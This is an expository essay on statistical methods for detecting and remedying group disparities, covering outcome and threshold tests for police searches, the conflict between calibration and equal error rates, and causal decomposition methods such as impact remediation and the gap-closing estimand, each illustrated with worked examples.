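The usual way to look for bias in such decisions is to compare how often officials decide against each group, which is called a benchmark test. This can mislead when the groups differ in ways the data do not record. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the success rates of the decisions instead. He reasoned that if a bank applies one standard to everybody, its minority and White borrowers should repay at the same rate, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*). If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank is probably lending only to exceptionally good minority applicants. Similarly, if police searches of one group succeed less often, this suggests that officers search that group on weaker evidence.

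This *outcome test* is attractive because the researcher doesn't need to know everything the official knew, but in the example it would wrongly indicate bias against group A. Officers apply a double standard if the driver at the margin, the least risky one they would still search, is riskier in one group than in the other. The success rate is an average over everyone they search, including drivers far above the threshold. These averages can differ between groups even when officers apply the same threshold to everyone, a problem called infra-marginality.

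*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) extends the point to error rates, which also depend on people far from the threshold. A rule that holds everyone to one standard will therefore usually produce unequal error rates. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) defines a comparison at the margin instead:

$$E[Y \mid R = t,\ \text{group A}] = E[Y \mid R = t,\ \text{group B}].$$

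Y is the outcome, R is the score and t is the threshold. An auditor can check this for an algorithm, which records its scores, but roadside officers do not write down a probability.

The outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose officers keep the 20 percent threshold for group A but search every driver in group B. They would find contraband on 65 of the 200 drivers in group B, a success rate of 32.5 percent. That is higher than group A's 25 percent, so the test would still indicate bias against group A.

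Simoiu and colleagues review two earlier remedies. In 2001, John Knowles and colleagues argued that drivers who expect more searches will carry less contraband, until the average success rate of searches equals the rate at the margin. Critics replied that drivers would have to know their own chance of being searched. In 2006, Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang compared the decisions of officers of different races, but this method can't detect a bias shared by all the officers.

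### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the threshold directly. For each race in each police department, a researcher can observe the search rate and the success rate. But those two numbers depend on three unknowns: the drivers' average risk, how widely their risks vary, and the threshold.

In their illustration, police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and 39 and 44 percent of those searches succeed. The search thresholds could be 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue drivers, which would be bias against red drivers. But if blue drivers' risks vary more widely, the same four figures could come from thresholds of 30 percent for red drivers and 25 percent for blue drivers. The bias would then be against blue drivers, while the benchmark and outcome tests would both wrongly indicate bias against red drivers.

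To resolve this, Simoiu and colleagues' *threshold test* assumes that risks follow a flexible family of curves, and that the average and spread of risk in each department combine a part that depends on race with a part that depends on the department. For four racial groups in 100 departments, these assumptions reduce the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments from 2009 to 2014.

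| Driver's race | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The gap in success rates between White and Black drivers is small, but the gap in their estimated thresholds is much larger. The threshold for Asian drivers is close to that for White drivers, although the lower success rate for Asian drivers would suggest bias.

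In Raleigh, 16 percent of searches of Black drivers succeeded, compared with 13 percent for White drivers, so the outcome test indicated bias against White drivers. The threshold test gave the opposite result, with thresholds of 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for White drivers. One possible reason is that searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of White drivers. These searches usually succeed, so they raise the average success rate for Black drivers without showing how officers treat less obvious cases.

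*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in state patrol records from 2011 to 2015. Searches of White drivers and of Black drivers each succeeded 28 percent of the time, but the estimated thresholds for searching were 20 percent for White drivers and 16 percent for Black drivers.

How much weight these thresholds deserve depends on the added assumptions. Simoiu and colleagues ran the test with days of the week in place of races and found little difference between days, as one would hope. The racial gap also remained when they included only searches that legally required strong evidence. But the records do not include which crimes officers suspected. If officers searched on weaker evidence when they suspected a more serious crime, and suspected Black drivers of such crimes more often, the thresholds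 would differ for a reason the test cannot identify. The test also cannot show whether such suspicions were fair.

### Requiring two tests to agree

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) offer a simpler remedy. Their *robust outcome test* indicates bias against a group only if officers search its members more often than members of other groups and those searches succeed less often.

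They prove that this conclusion is correct under one main condition, which is that as risk rises, the share of people at that risk who belong to a given group either only rises or only falls. If group B is the riskier group, a single threshold would make searches of B at least as successful as searches of A, so a lower success rate means that B faces a lower threshold. If group B is the less risky group, a single threshold would mean searching B no more often than A, so a higher search rate means that B faces a lower threshold. Both cases lead to the same conclusion, so the researcher doesn't need to know which group is riskier.

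The condition rules out situations like the one in the second explanation of the red and blue drivers, where one group's risks vary much more than the other's. The opening example doesn't meet the condition either, because group B makes up half of the drivers at 5 percent risk, none at 25 percent and all at 60 percent. The test still doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion there, because police search half of each group and the result is therefore inconclusive.

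Gaebler and Goel estimated risks in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and found that the condition held approximately in all four. In simulations based on those data, the test nearly always identified the right group when its result was conclusive. They then applied it to 2.8 million stops made by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The test indicated bias against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people.

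They consider that last result implausible given earlier research. Some of that research is their own, so the proof is a better reason to prefer the new test. The test does not measure how large a double standard is, and it can't distinguish intent from error. For example, a bank that applies a single cut-off to scores that underestimate one group's chance of repaying is holding that group to a higher standard, even if it doesn't intend to.

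### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A risk score is *calibrated* within groups if, among the members of each group with a given score, the share who have the outcome matches the score. The officers' estimates in the opening example are calibrated, since 25 percent of the drivers they rate at 25 percent carry contraband, and the same holds at 5 and 60 percent. The error rates are still unequal, and not just because of the particular numbers in this example.

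The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as similar White defendants to have a high-risk label. The tool's maker replied that defendants with that label reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both could be right. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, and let PPV be the success rate. The false and true positive rates, FPR and TPR, then satisfy

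$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

The false positive rate is 0.176 × 3 × 0.833 = 0.44 for group A, whose base rate is 15 percent, and 0.481 × 0.667 × 0.923 = 0.30 for group B, whose base rate is 32.5 percent. If two groups have the same success rate and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Base rates did differ in the COMPAS data, where 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended.

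Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves, without any threshold. Let x be a group's average score among people who have the outcome and y its average among people who do not. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, so

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}.$$

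If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0 and the fraction on the right is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

In the opening example, innocent drivers have an average risk score of 14 percent in group A and 21 percent in group B. By that measure, the officers' estimates are less favorable to innocent drivers in group B, even though police search innocent drivers in group A more often.

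*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that decisions based on a calibrated score can have equal error rates across groups if they need not follow a single threshold. To give group B the same error rates as group A, police could search about 88 of the 100 group B drivers at 60 percent risk and about 26 of the 100 at 5 percent risk. The scores would still be accurate. But police would let about 12 drivers at 60 percent risk go unsearched while searching every group A driver at 25 percent risk, and innocent drivers in group B would face more searches than before, with no benefit to group A.

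The conflict extends beyond race. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical argument against measuring fairness by equal false positive rates, notes that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between racial groups.

### Why the best possible predictor performs unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that better data and models would not, in general, close these gaps. They consider how the best possible predictor would perform in settings where the aim is to predict accurately for every group, and find that its performance depends on how the groups differ.

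- *Covariate shift*: the groups have different mixes of recorded characteristics, but people with the same record have the same risk.
- *Outcome shift*: the groups have the same mix of records, but the same record implies a different risk in each group.
- *Label shift*: the outcome comes before the record, as a disease comes before its symptoms. The disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms in both.

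They also study *presentation shift*, where a disease is equally common in both groups but produces different symptoms, and combinations of these patterns.

The opening example could be a case of covariate shift. Suppose drivers with clean, doubtful and bad records have risks of 5, 25 and 60 percent, whichever group they belong to. Group A has clean and doubtful records, and group B has clean and bad ones. The example could equally be a case of outcome shift. Suppose half of each group has a clean record and half has a flagged one, and a flag implies a 25 percent risk in group A but a 60 percent risk in group B. Both cases would produce the same table of searches.

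Covariate shift and outcome shift would call for different remedies. Under covariate shift, adding a driver's group to the model would not improve its predictions. Under outcome shift, a model without that information would give every flagged driver the average risk of 42.5 percent, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. Adding group membership would correct both scores, but it may be unlawful, since American police may use race to decide whom to search only in limited circumstances, such as when they have a specific description of a suspect.

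Under label shift, by contrast, two groups can have equal error rates even when a positive result is much more reliable in one of them. Suppose 10 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second are ill, and a medical test is positive for 80 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people in both groups. A positive result then means a 47 percent chance of illness in the first group and 84 percent in the second. A model that used group membership could give each patient a more accurate probability, but its error rates would generally differ between the groups.

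If the score R and the outcome Y have the same joint distribution in each group, every measure that depends only on R and Y will be equal across groups. Pfohl and colleagues find that optimal prediction does not guarantee this in any of their settings. Different measures can also favour different groups. In the opening example, the success rate and both error rates are better for group B, but log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower, is 0.38 for group A and 0.44 for group B.

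Where groups differ, Pfohl and colleagues draw a two-headed arrow in these diagrams instead of treating group membership as a cause. The arrow stands for an unrecorded factor, such as poor housing in health data, that is more common in one group and affects the record or the outcome. An analyst still has to make causal assumptions about how the data arose, such as whether the recorded characteristics lead to the outcome or result from it, but doesn't have to imagine a patient as a member of another race.

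### Reweighting to find the source of a gap

Pfohl and colleagues propose checking whether a specific difference between the groups accounts for a gap in performance. The analyst picks a characteristic V and reweights the whole population so that V is distributed as it is in group g. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of V belongs to g. The analyst then calculates

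$$T_g = E[m \mid \text{group } g] - M_g,$$

where m is a performance measure, such as log loss, and M_g is its value in the reweighted population. If T_g is zero, apart from sampling error, the difference in V is enough to account for the gap between group g and the population.

| V, the characteristic held equal | What a value of zero is consistent with |
|---|---|
| The record | People with the same record have the same risk in every group (covariate shift) |
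| The outcome | People with the same outcome have similar records in every group (label shift) |
| The score | The same score implies the same risk in every group |

The first two rows apply to models that do not use group membership.

This method can distinguish between the two explanations of the searches. In the outcome-shift version, both groups have the same mix of clean and flagged records, so reweighting by record changes nothing. The success rate is 42.5 percent in the whole population and 25 percent in group A, so T is −17.5 points, and differences in records do not explain the gap. In the covariate-shift version, reweighting the population to match group A removes the flagged records and leaves a success rate of 25 percent, the same as group A's, so T is zero.

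That zero is weak evidence, though, because only group A has doubtful records. The reweighted searches are group A's own searches, so T would have been zero whatever the cause of the gap. Pfohl and colleagues warn of this problem wherever the recorded characteristics almost reveal a person's group. Controlling for those characteristics will then seem to explain the gap even under outcome shift.

### Simulations and census data

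Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, training models on 50,000 cases and evaluating them on another 20,000 in each setting. The results generally matched the theory. Controlling for the record removed the gap in log loss only under covariate shift or when group membership could be predicted almost perfectly from the record. Controlling for the outcome generally removed the gap only under label shift, and only if the model did not use group membership. Except under covariate shift or when the record almost perfectly predicted group membership, adding group membership to the model generally improved predictions, but it often raised both the true and false positive rates, or lowered both.

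They also used US Census Bureau survey records from California to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a low-income person had public health insurance. The base rates differed widely between groups. About 50 percent of White workers and 20 percent of Hispanic workers earned more than $50,000, while 51 percent of Black people and 30 percent of White people in the insurance data had public insurance.

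Adding race or ethnicity improved income predictions only slightly, and recorded characteristics such as occupation and education accounted for more of the performance gaps. For insurance, adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the recorded characteristics generally did not account for the gaps. People with similar records therefore seem to differ in insurance coverage by race. The analysis does not identify why, and the cause could be something the survey did not ask about.

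### When the data leave people out

The results so far assume that the data represent the people on whom the model will be used. Pfohl and colleagues find that the effect of selection bias depends on what determines who enters the data. If entry depends only on characteristics the model uses, the best predictor in the selected data is also the best predictor for everyone. If entry depends on the outcome alone, a model that uses group membership will give wrong probabilities, but a given score will still mean the same thing in every group. If entry depends on the outcome together with group membership or the record, a given score may not mean the same thing in every group.

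For example, suppose the search records omit half of group A's innocent drivers but none of group B's. For every 100 group A drivers at 25 percent risk, the records would include 25 carriers and about 37 innocent drivers, so a model fitted to them would estimate the risk at 40 percent and look perfectly calibrated in those data. Neither an ordinary comparison of groups nor the reweighted one could reveal the error without outside knowledge of who was missing.

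### Bad models that pass the tests

The reweighting method also assumes that the model fits the data well. Under covariate shift, even a bad model will pass the test that controls for the record, as long as it ignores group membership. For example, a model that gave high scores to clean records and low scores to bad ones would pass, because it would be equally wrong about people with the same record in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues therefore advise using the method alongside the ordinary group comparison, and leave separating poor fit from unavoidable error to future work.

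Controlling for the score has the same weakness. Suppose a model gives every driver their group's base rate, 15 percent in group A and 32.5 percent in group B. These scores are calibrated, so the model passes this test. Police using a 20 percent threshold would search everyone in group B, including 100 drivers at 5 percent risk, and nobody in group A. Lenders that practised redlining similarly ignored information about individuals.

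### Who bears the errors

Even when base rates explain unequal error rates, people in the group with the higher rate still suffer the consequences. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if one group's harmless members get higher risk scores than another's, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova calculates that when a high-risk label brings a fixed penalty, the difference in the average penalty between the two groups' innocent members is the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If each search takes 30 minutes, innocent drivers lose an average of 13 minutes in group A and 9 in group B. When selection is a benefit, such as extra medical care, the true positive rate matters more. The rule in the opening example would then miss 17 percent of the people in group A who needed care and 8 percent of those in group B.

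I think an unequal error rate is most useful as a reason to look for better information. Suppose new evidence divided group A's 100 drivers at 25 percent risk into 50 at 10 percent and 50 at 40 percent. With the same threshold, police would search only the higher-risk 50. The number of innocent drivers searched would fall from 75 to 30, and the false positive rate from 44 to 18 percent, but police would catch only 20 carriers instead of 25. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cautions that the available data often leave designers little room for such changes. But an institution that has collected worse information about one group is partly responsible for the resulting errors.

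Equal error rates can also hide harm. Suppose police in the opening example stopped another 200 drivers from group A, all at 5 percent risk, and searched none of them. The false positive rate for group A would fall from 44 to 21 percent, below group B's, because the 190 additional innocent drivers enlarge the denominator. Anyone who judged the police by that rate alone would see an improvement, even though police would still have searched the same 75 innocent drivers and would have stopped 200 more people.

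## From a measured gap to a choice of intervention

A city may know exactly how exam rates differ between its racial groups and still not know which schools to fund. Bynum and colleagues developed impact remediation to help with this choice. An institution lists the actions it can afford and uses a causal model of those actions to find the plan that would reduce the measured disparity most.

### The parts of an impact remediation problem

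The method sorts the same people both into the social groups whose outcomes the institution compares, such as racial groups, and into the units it can act on, such as schools or neighbourhoods. These groups and units rarely coincide. A city can pay for a teacher at a school but usually can't reserve that teacher for one racial group, so each action affects a mixture of groups.

Let z be a plan, written as a list with a 1 for each unit that receives the intervention and a 0 for each unit that doesn't. The causal model predicts every group's rate in every unit under that plan. Each prediction depends on the whole list, because an action in one unit can affect people in another. Statisticians call this *interference*. Averaging group k's predicted rates over the units, with more weight on units that contain more of its members, gives the group's overall predicted rate, μ_k(z). The institution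 then looks for the plan that solves

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{j<k} |\mu_j(z) - \mu_k(z)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i \le b, \qquad \mu_k(z) \ge \mu_k(0)\ \text{for every } k.$$

The sum is over the gaps between all pairs of groups, b is the number of interventions the budget allows, and μ_k(0) is group k's predicted rate if the institution does nothing. The last condition, an optional "no harm" constraint, rules out any plan that would lower a group's rate.

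Bynum and colleagues allow other objectives. An institution with a minimum acceptable rate could find the smallest budget that would bring every group up to it. It could also compare groups within each school instead of across the city. A within-school comparison would miss a large part of the problem if Black and White students had equal rates at every school but Black students mostly attended schools where few people took the exam.

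### Two career fairs

Bynum and colleagues illustrate the method with an employer whose applicants come from two universities. Students of gender A apply less often than students of gender B, although both groups are equally interested in the job. The employer can afford a booth at only one university's career fair. Students can attend either fair, so a booth at one affects students from both universities.

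| | No booth | Booth at university 1 | Booth at university 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, university 1 (100 students) | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| A, university 2 (75 students) | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| B, university 1 (150 students) | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| B, university 2 (100 students) | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| All of group A | 7.9% | 15.7% | 15.0% |
| All of group B | 16.0% | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
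| Ratio, A to B | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The overall rates weight each university by its number of students. With no booth, for example, group A's rate is (100 × 0.10 + 75 × 0.05) / 175, or 7.9 percent. A booth at university 2 gives the smallest difference, so the method selects it.

A booth at university 1 brings no improvement in the difference between the groups' rates, which grows slightly from 8.1 to 8.3 percentage points. But the ratio rises from 0.49 to 0.65, because a gain of about 8 points doubles group A's rate and raises group B's by only half. An employer who looked at ratios would therefore see a large improvement from either booth.

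University 2 has the better ratio and the smaller difference, but a booth at university 1 would bring in more applications from both groups, about 28 from group A and 60 from group B, compared with 26 and 53 at university 2. If the employer wanted each group to reach an application rate of 20 percent, group A would fall short by 4.3 points with the booth at university 1 and by 5 points with the booth at university 2. Group B would pass 20 percent either way, so an employer with this aim should choose university 1.

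### Choosing 100 schools in New York

The larger example again uses the New York schools and the imagined offer of money for calculus teachers. Bynum and colleagues set a budget of 100 teachers for 490 schools. In their model, students can take calculus at their own school or at any of the five nearest, and a course helps less the farther away it is. They fitted the model separately for each racial group and used optimisation software to choose the schools.

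They compared their plans with one that follows Kusner and colleagues, which aims to maximize exam-taking while limiting counterfactual privilege. The changes below are percentages of each group's own rate, so a 1.76 percent rise for Black students is about 0.4 percentage points.

| | Observed exam rate | Change: least disparity | Change: least disparity with no harm | Change: counterfactual privilege |
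|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 24.3% | +0.24% | +0.54% | +0.69% |
| Black | 24.9% | +1.76% | +1.78% | +1.20% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 25.8% | +5.26% | +5.56% | +3.50% |
| Two or more races | 29.7% | −1.35% | 0 | +0.43% |
| White | 32.9% | +0.42% | +0.74% | +1.46% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 35.5% | +0.16% | +1.02% | +1.61% |
| Asian | 40.0% | +0.10% | +0.11% | +0.63% |
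| All students | | +0.66% | +0.85% | +0.95% |
| Predicted total disparity | | 1.386 | 1.394 | 1.435 |

With no new teachers, the model's total disparity, which is the sum of the gaps between all 21 pairs of groups, is 1.429, so the average gap is about 6.8 points. The plan with the least disparity reduces the average to 6.6 points. The counterfactual privilege plan, which has a different objective, increases the total disparity slightly but raises exam-taking more. Hispanic students, who have the lowest rate, would gain most from the counterfactual privilege plan.

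The least-disparity plan lowers the predicted rate for students of two or more races. This doesn't change the total disparity because three groups have higher rates and three have lower ones, so the gaps with the higher groups grow by as much as the gaps with the lower groups shrink. Hiring calculus teachers seems unlikely to discourage these students from taking an entrance exam, so the predicted fall may be an error in the fitted model. Bynum and colleagues note that understanding such a result would require a full analysis of the model's fit.

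The choice of groups also affected which schools received money. When Bynum and colleagues divided each racial group by sex, making 14 groups, the software selected a considerably different set of schools. The newly selected schools had a larger share of girls, and the share of Black students changed noticeably.

These results are not a guide to where New York should send teachers. The policy is hypothetical, the model is deliberately simple, and Bynum and colleagues left it to later work to test rigorously how much the results depend on the model's assumptions. The predicted improvement is also small compared with the model's errors. The disparity calculated from the observed rates is about 1.51, which differs from the model's starting figure by 0.08, while the best plan reduces the disparity by only 0.04.

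### Effects that differ between groups

An action changes a gap by the difference between its effects on the two groups. A booth at university 2 raises group B's application rate by 5.0 points and group A's by 7.1, so the gap shrinks by 2.1 points, from 8.1 to 6.0. A booth at university 1 raises the rates by 8.0 and 7.9 points, so the gap barely changes.

An action can therefore improve outcomes and still widen a gap. Qiu (2025), in *Public Financing and Racial Disparities*, studied increases in local government spending that were not a response to local conditions. The increases improved employment, working hours and incomes for White residents but not for Black or Hispanic residents. Test scores also rose for White students but not for Black or Hispanic students, so the racial gap in achievement grew.

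An action can have a larger effect in one group because it reaches more people in that group or because it works better for the people it reaches. *Estimating effects of hypothetical public health interventions on health disparities* models the two possibilities separately. The distinction matters because low take-up requires better outreach, while a treatment that works poorly for one group needs changing.

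According to *Centering Equity in Evidence‐Informed Decision Making*, studies of programmes aimed at a disadvantaged group often report that group's improvement without checking whether the gap narrowed. If a programme raised vaccination rates by 5 points in the target group while a national campaign raised them by 5 points among everyone else, the gap would be unchanged. The programme might still have prevented the gap from growing, but showing that requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

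A trial can provide that estimate. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* proposes estimating each racial group's average outcome with and without the intervention, using the design of a health trial called the RICH LIFE Project. A researcher can use these four averages to report the effect on both the difference and the ratio. Reporting both would have revealed the disagreement over the booth at university 1.

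### The gap-closing estimand

Many researchers have no list of schools or clinics to choose from. They want to know how much of a gap would remain if some treatment, such as access to college, were equal across groups. Lundberg (2024), in *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, gives this quantity its name. An estimand is whatever a study is trying to estimate. For two groups A and B and a treatment set to the value t for everyone, the gap-closing estimand is

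$$E[Y(t) \mid \text{group A}] - E[Y(t) \mid \text{group B}],$$

where Y(t) is the outcome a person would have with that treatment. The treatment changes and the person's group stays the same.

An invented example shows why the researcher has to specify how the treatment would be equalised.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average income if nobody attended college | $30,000 | $26,000 |
| Average gain from college, whole group | $20,000 | $15,000 |
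| Average gain from college, those who attend | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Share who attend | 60% | 30% |
| Actual average income | $42,000 | $32,000 |

The actual gap is $10,000. If everyone attended college, group A would average $50,000 and group B $41,000, leaving a gap of $9,000. If nobody attended, the gap would be $4,000. If a random 60 percent of each group attended, it would be $7,000. The software that accompanies Lundberg's article supports all three interventions, and its guide, *Concepts in detail*, also describes the option of giving each person a different probability of treatment.

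Yu and Elwert divide a gap like this into four parts. Let p be a group's attendance rate, τ its average gain from college, and c the covariance between attending and gaining, which is positive when the people who attend are those who gain most. The gap is then

$$\underbrace{4{,}000}_{\text{without college}} + \underbrace{(p_A - p_B)\,\tau_B}_{4{,}500} + \underbrace{p_A(\tau_A - \tau_B)}_{3{,}000} + \underbrace{(c_A - c_B)}_{-1{,}500} = 10{,}000.$$

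Each part corresponds to a step in an imagined intervention. Choosing at random who attends within each group, without changing the attendance rates, would widen the gap to $11,500, because group B would lose the advantage of sending the people who benefit most. Raising group B's attendance to 60 percent would then reduce the gap to $7,000. Abolishing college would reduce it to $4,000. A policymaker could take only some of these steps, and few would want to abolish college. Under the formula, if group B gained nothing from college on average, sending more of its members at random would not narrow the gap, however unequal attendance was.

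In real data, nobody observes what a person who skipped college would have earned with a degree. *Concepts in detail* states the assumption needed to estimate this. Let X be a person's group, L the recorded facts that affect both attendance and income, such as school grades, and T = 1 for people who attended. Then

$$E[Y(1) \mid X, L] = E[Y \mid X, L, T = 1].$$

The assumption is that, within each group, graduates with given grades earn on average what everyone in the group with those grades would have earned by attending. This fails if the graduates were also more ambitious and nobody recorded ambition. We cannot test this assumption with the data. People in each group with any given grades must also have some chance of attending, or there would be no similar graduates from whom to estimate what they would have earned.

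A researcher can model income, model who attends, or do both. Using both models gives a "doubly robust" estimate, which approaches the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. It does not protect against a missing cause such as ambition.

### Equalising jobs to reduce a health gap

In *The Causal Impact of Segregation on a Disparity*, Lundberg (2025) applies this approach to occupations and disability. The study followed 244,224 employed Americans aged 25 to 60 with no disability that limited their work. A year later, about 2.7 percent of the Black workers and 2.2 percent of the White workers reported one. Black workers are more likely to hold dangerous jobs, so Lundberg asked how the gap would change if race no longer influenced who held which job.

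The calculation has four steps.

1. Define a fair rule for assigning jobs. Each person's chance of holding an occupation becomes the share of all people with the same level of education who hold it.
2. Using records of people's health, age, sex, education and other characteristics, estimate how the risk of disability varies across 451 occupations, separately for each racial group.
3. Predict each person's risk in each occupation, and average these risks using the probabilities from step 1.
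4. Average the results within each racial group and compare them.

The estimated gap between Black and White workers fell from 0.59 to 0.35 percentage points. The rule left some segregation in place because it did not change differences in education. Lundberg chose this rule partly because the data contain no information about, for example, how people who never finished high school would fare as high school teachers.

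The result describes what would happen if a few people received jobs under the new rule, not if the whole labour market were reorganised. If many more White people became roofers, Lundberg suggests, they might use their political power to demand better safety harnesses, and roofing would become less dangerous. The estimate also depends on the health records being detailed enough. If people with undetected health problems tend to end up in certain occupations, the model will wrongly attribute to those occupations disabilities that would have developed anyway.

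### Changing one group's treatment to match another's

Jackson's version of causal decomposition, set out in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, divides a gap into the part an intervention would remove and the part that would remain. The intervention changes treatment only for the disadvantaged group. In the blood pressure example, doctors would intensify treatment for Black patients as often as they now do for White patients with the same allowable characteristics, such as initial blood pressure and diabetes.

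Suppose all the patients are alike in those characteristics. Doctors intensify treatment for 40 percent of Black patients and 60 percent of White patients. Six months later, blood pressure is still high in 30 percent of the Black patients whose treatment was intensified and 50 percent of the other Black patients. It is still high in 34 percent of White patients overall.

| | Black patients | White patients | Gap |
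|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42% | 34% | 8 points |
| After the intervention | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38% | 34% | 4 points |

Equalising treatment would cut the gap from 8 points to 4. The calculation uses the effect of treatment on Black patients, because only their treatment changes.

Allowable characteristics define the intervention, but the researcher may need other characteristics to estimate its effect. Private insurance, for example, may influence both who receives intensified treatment and whose blood pressure improves, so the researcher has to adjust for it when estimating the effect of treatment. But it should not determine who gets treated under the imagined policy. Suppose doctors intensified treatment for 70 percent of insured patients and 30 percent of uninsured patients, whatever their race. Giving Black patients the same treatment rate as White patients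 with the same insurance would then change nothing, and uninsured patients would still be at a disadvantage.

The main assumption is that no unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the later blood pressure of Black patients. If doctors intensified treatment for patients who seemed likely to take their pills, but didn't record who those patients were, the method would overestimate the benefit of treating more people. The groups must also overlap, meaning that Black patients have White counterparts with the same allowable characteristics whose treatment they could receive. Finally, a treatment must have the same effect whether it results from a policy or a doctor's choice.

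### Work experience and pay in Germany

The German study of pay, *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework*, uses a closely related method. Its 2017 survey data covered 6,182 women, who earned €16.96 an hour on average, and 5,742 men, who earned €21.94. The researcher modeled how men's jobs and work experience varied with age and education, then simulated giving each woman a random set of job characteristics and experience typical of men of her age and education. A model fitted to women's wages then predicted what she would earn.

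This gave an estimate that 71 percent of the gap would disappear, with a 95 percent interval from 63 to 80 percent. Changing only work experience would remove 26 percent of the gap, more than changing any other single characteristic. Women in the simulation still received women's pay for their assigned jobs, so the remaining gap includes any lower pay for the same work.

These percentages refer to the logarithm of hourly pay, so they can't be converted directly into euros. They also depend on the assumption that nothing missing from the survey affects both people's jobs and their wages. Even if that is true, the estimates describe outcomes, not a policy. Giving women as much work experience as men might require cheaper childcare, longer leave for fathers or different working hours, and each of these could affect pay in other ways.

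### Remedies that do not match causes

Such results don't establish what caused a gap, because a policy can narrow a gap without having caused it. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, is a clear example. *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* used surveys from 2010 to 2018 to compare people just under and just over 65, the age at which most Americans become eligible. Before 65, the share who had gone without seeing a doctor because of the cost was 17.9 percentage points higher among Hispanic people than among White people. Eligibility reduced that share by 7 points for Hispanic people and 3 points for White people, so the gap narrowed by 4 points.

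Unequal eligibility for Medicare at 65 could not have caused the earlier gap, because people in both groups were still too young to qualify by age. Medicare narrowed the gap by helping with a problem that was more common among Hispanic people, whatever its cause. A government can therefore use a remedy without first establishing what caused a disparity. But it would be a mistake to cite the remedy's success as evidence about the cause.

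Conversely, removing a real disadvantage can widen a gap. Hispanic workers in Lundberg's study held more dangerous jobs than White workers but were less likely to develop a disability, partly because they were younger and more often immigrants. Assigning jobs by education alone would have lowered their risk further and widened the gap with White workers by an estimated 77 percent. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change, but if it is right, an institution that only minimised absolute gaps would count the fairer job assignment as making this gap worse.

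### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A gap also closes if the better-off group becomes worse off. Philosophers who raise the *levelling-down objection* to equality argue that, if equality were valuable in itself, taking an advantage away from one group would be good in some way even when nobody benefited.

The German results contain a realistic example. About 90 percent of the men but only 40 percent of the women worked full time. The study estimated what would happen if both groups worked full time at the overall rate of 64 percent. The pay gap would shrink by 30 percent, but nine-tenths of that reduction would come from lower wages for men, whose average log wage would fall by 2.4 percent while women's would rise by only 0.3 percent. A report that gave only the 30 percent figure would greatly overstate how much the policy would help women.

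The "no harm" constraint prevents this kind of loss, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because it only compares a plan with doing nothing. A booth at university 2 passes because both groups apply more often than they would without a booth, even though both would apply more often still if the employer went to university 1. In New York, every group, including those with the lowest exam rates, does worse under the least-disparity plan than under the plan with the constraint.

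An institution could avoid such choices by rejecting any plan if another affordable plan would be better for every group. This would rule out the booth at university 2 and leave the employer with a gap of 8 points instead of 6.

That trade is less obviously right when people compete for a fixed number of places. If the employer has ten jobs and hires applicants at random, group A can expect to get 3.1 of them with a booth at university 1 and 3.3 with one at university 2. Group A would send fewer applications from university 2's fair but face less competition from group B. The levelling-down objection is therefore weaker for jobs than for health, where one patient's recovery doesn't usually reduce another's chances.

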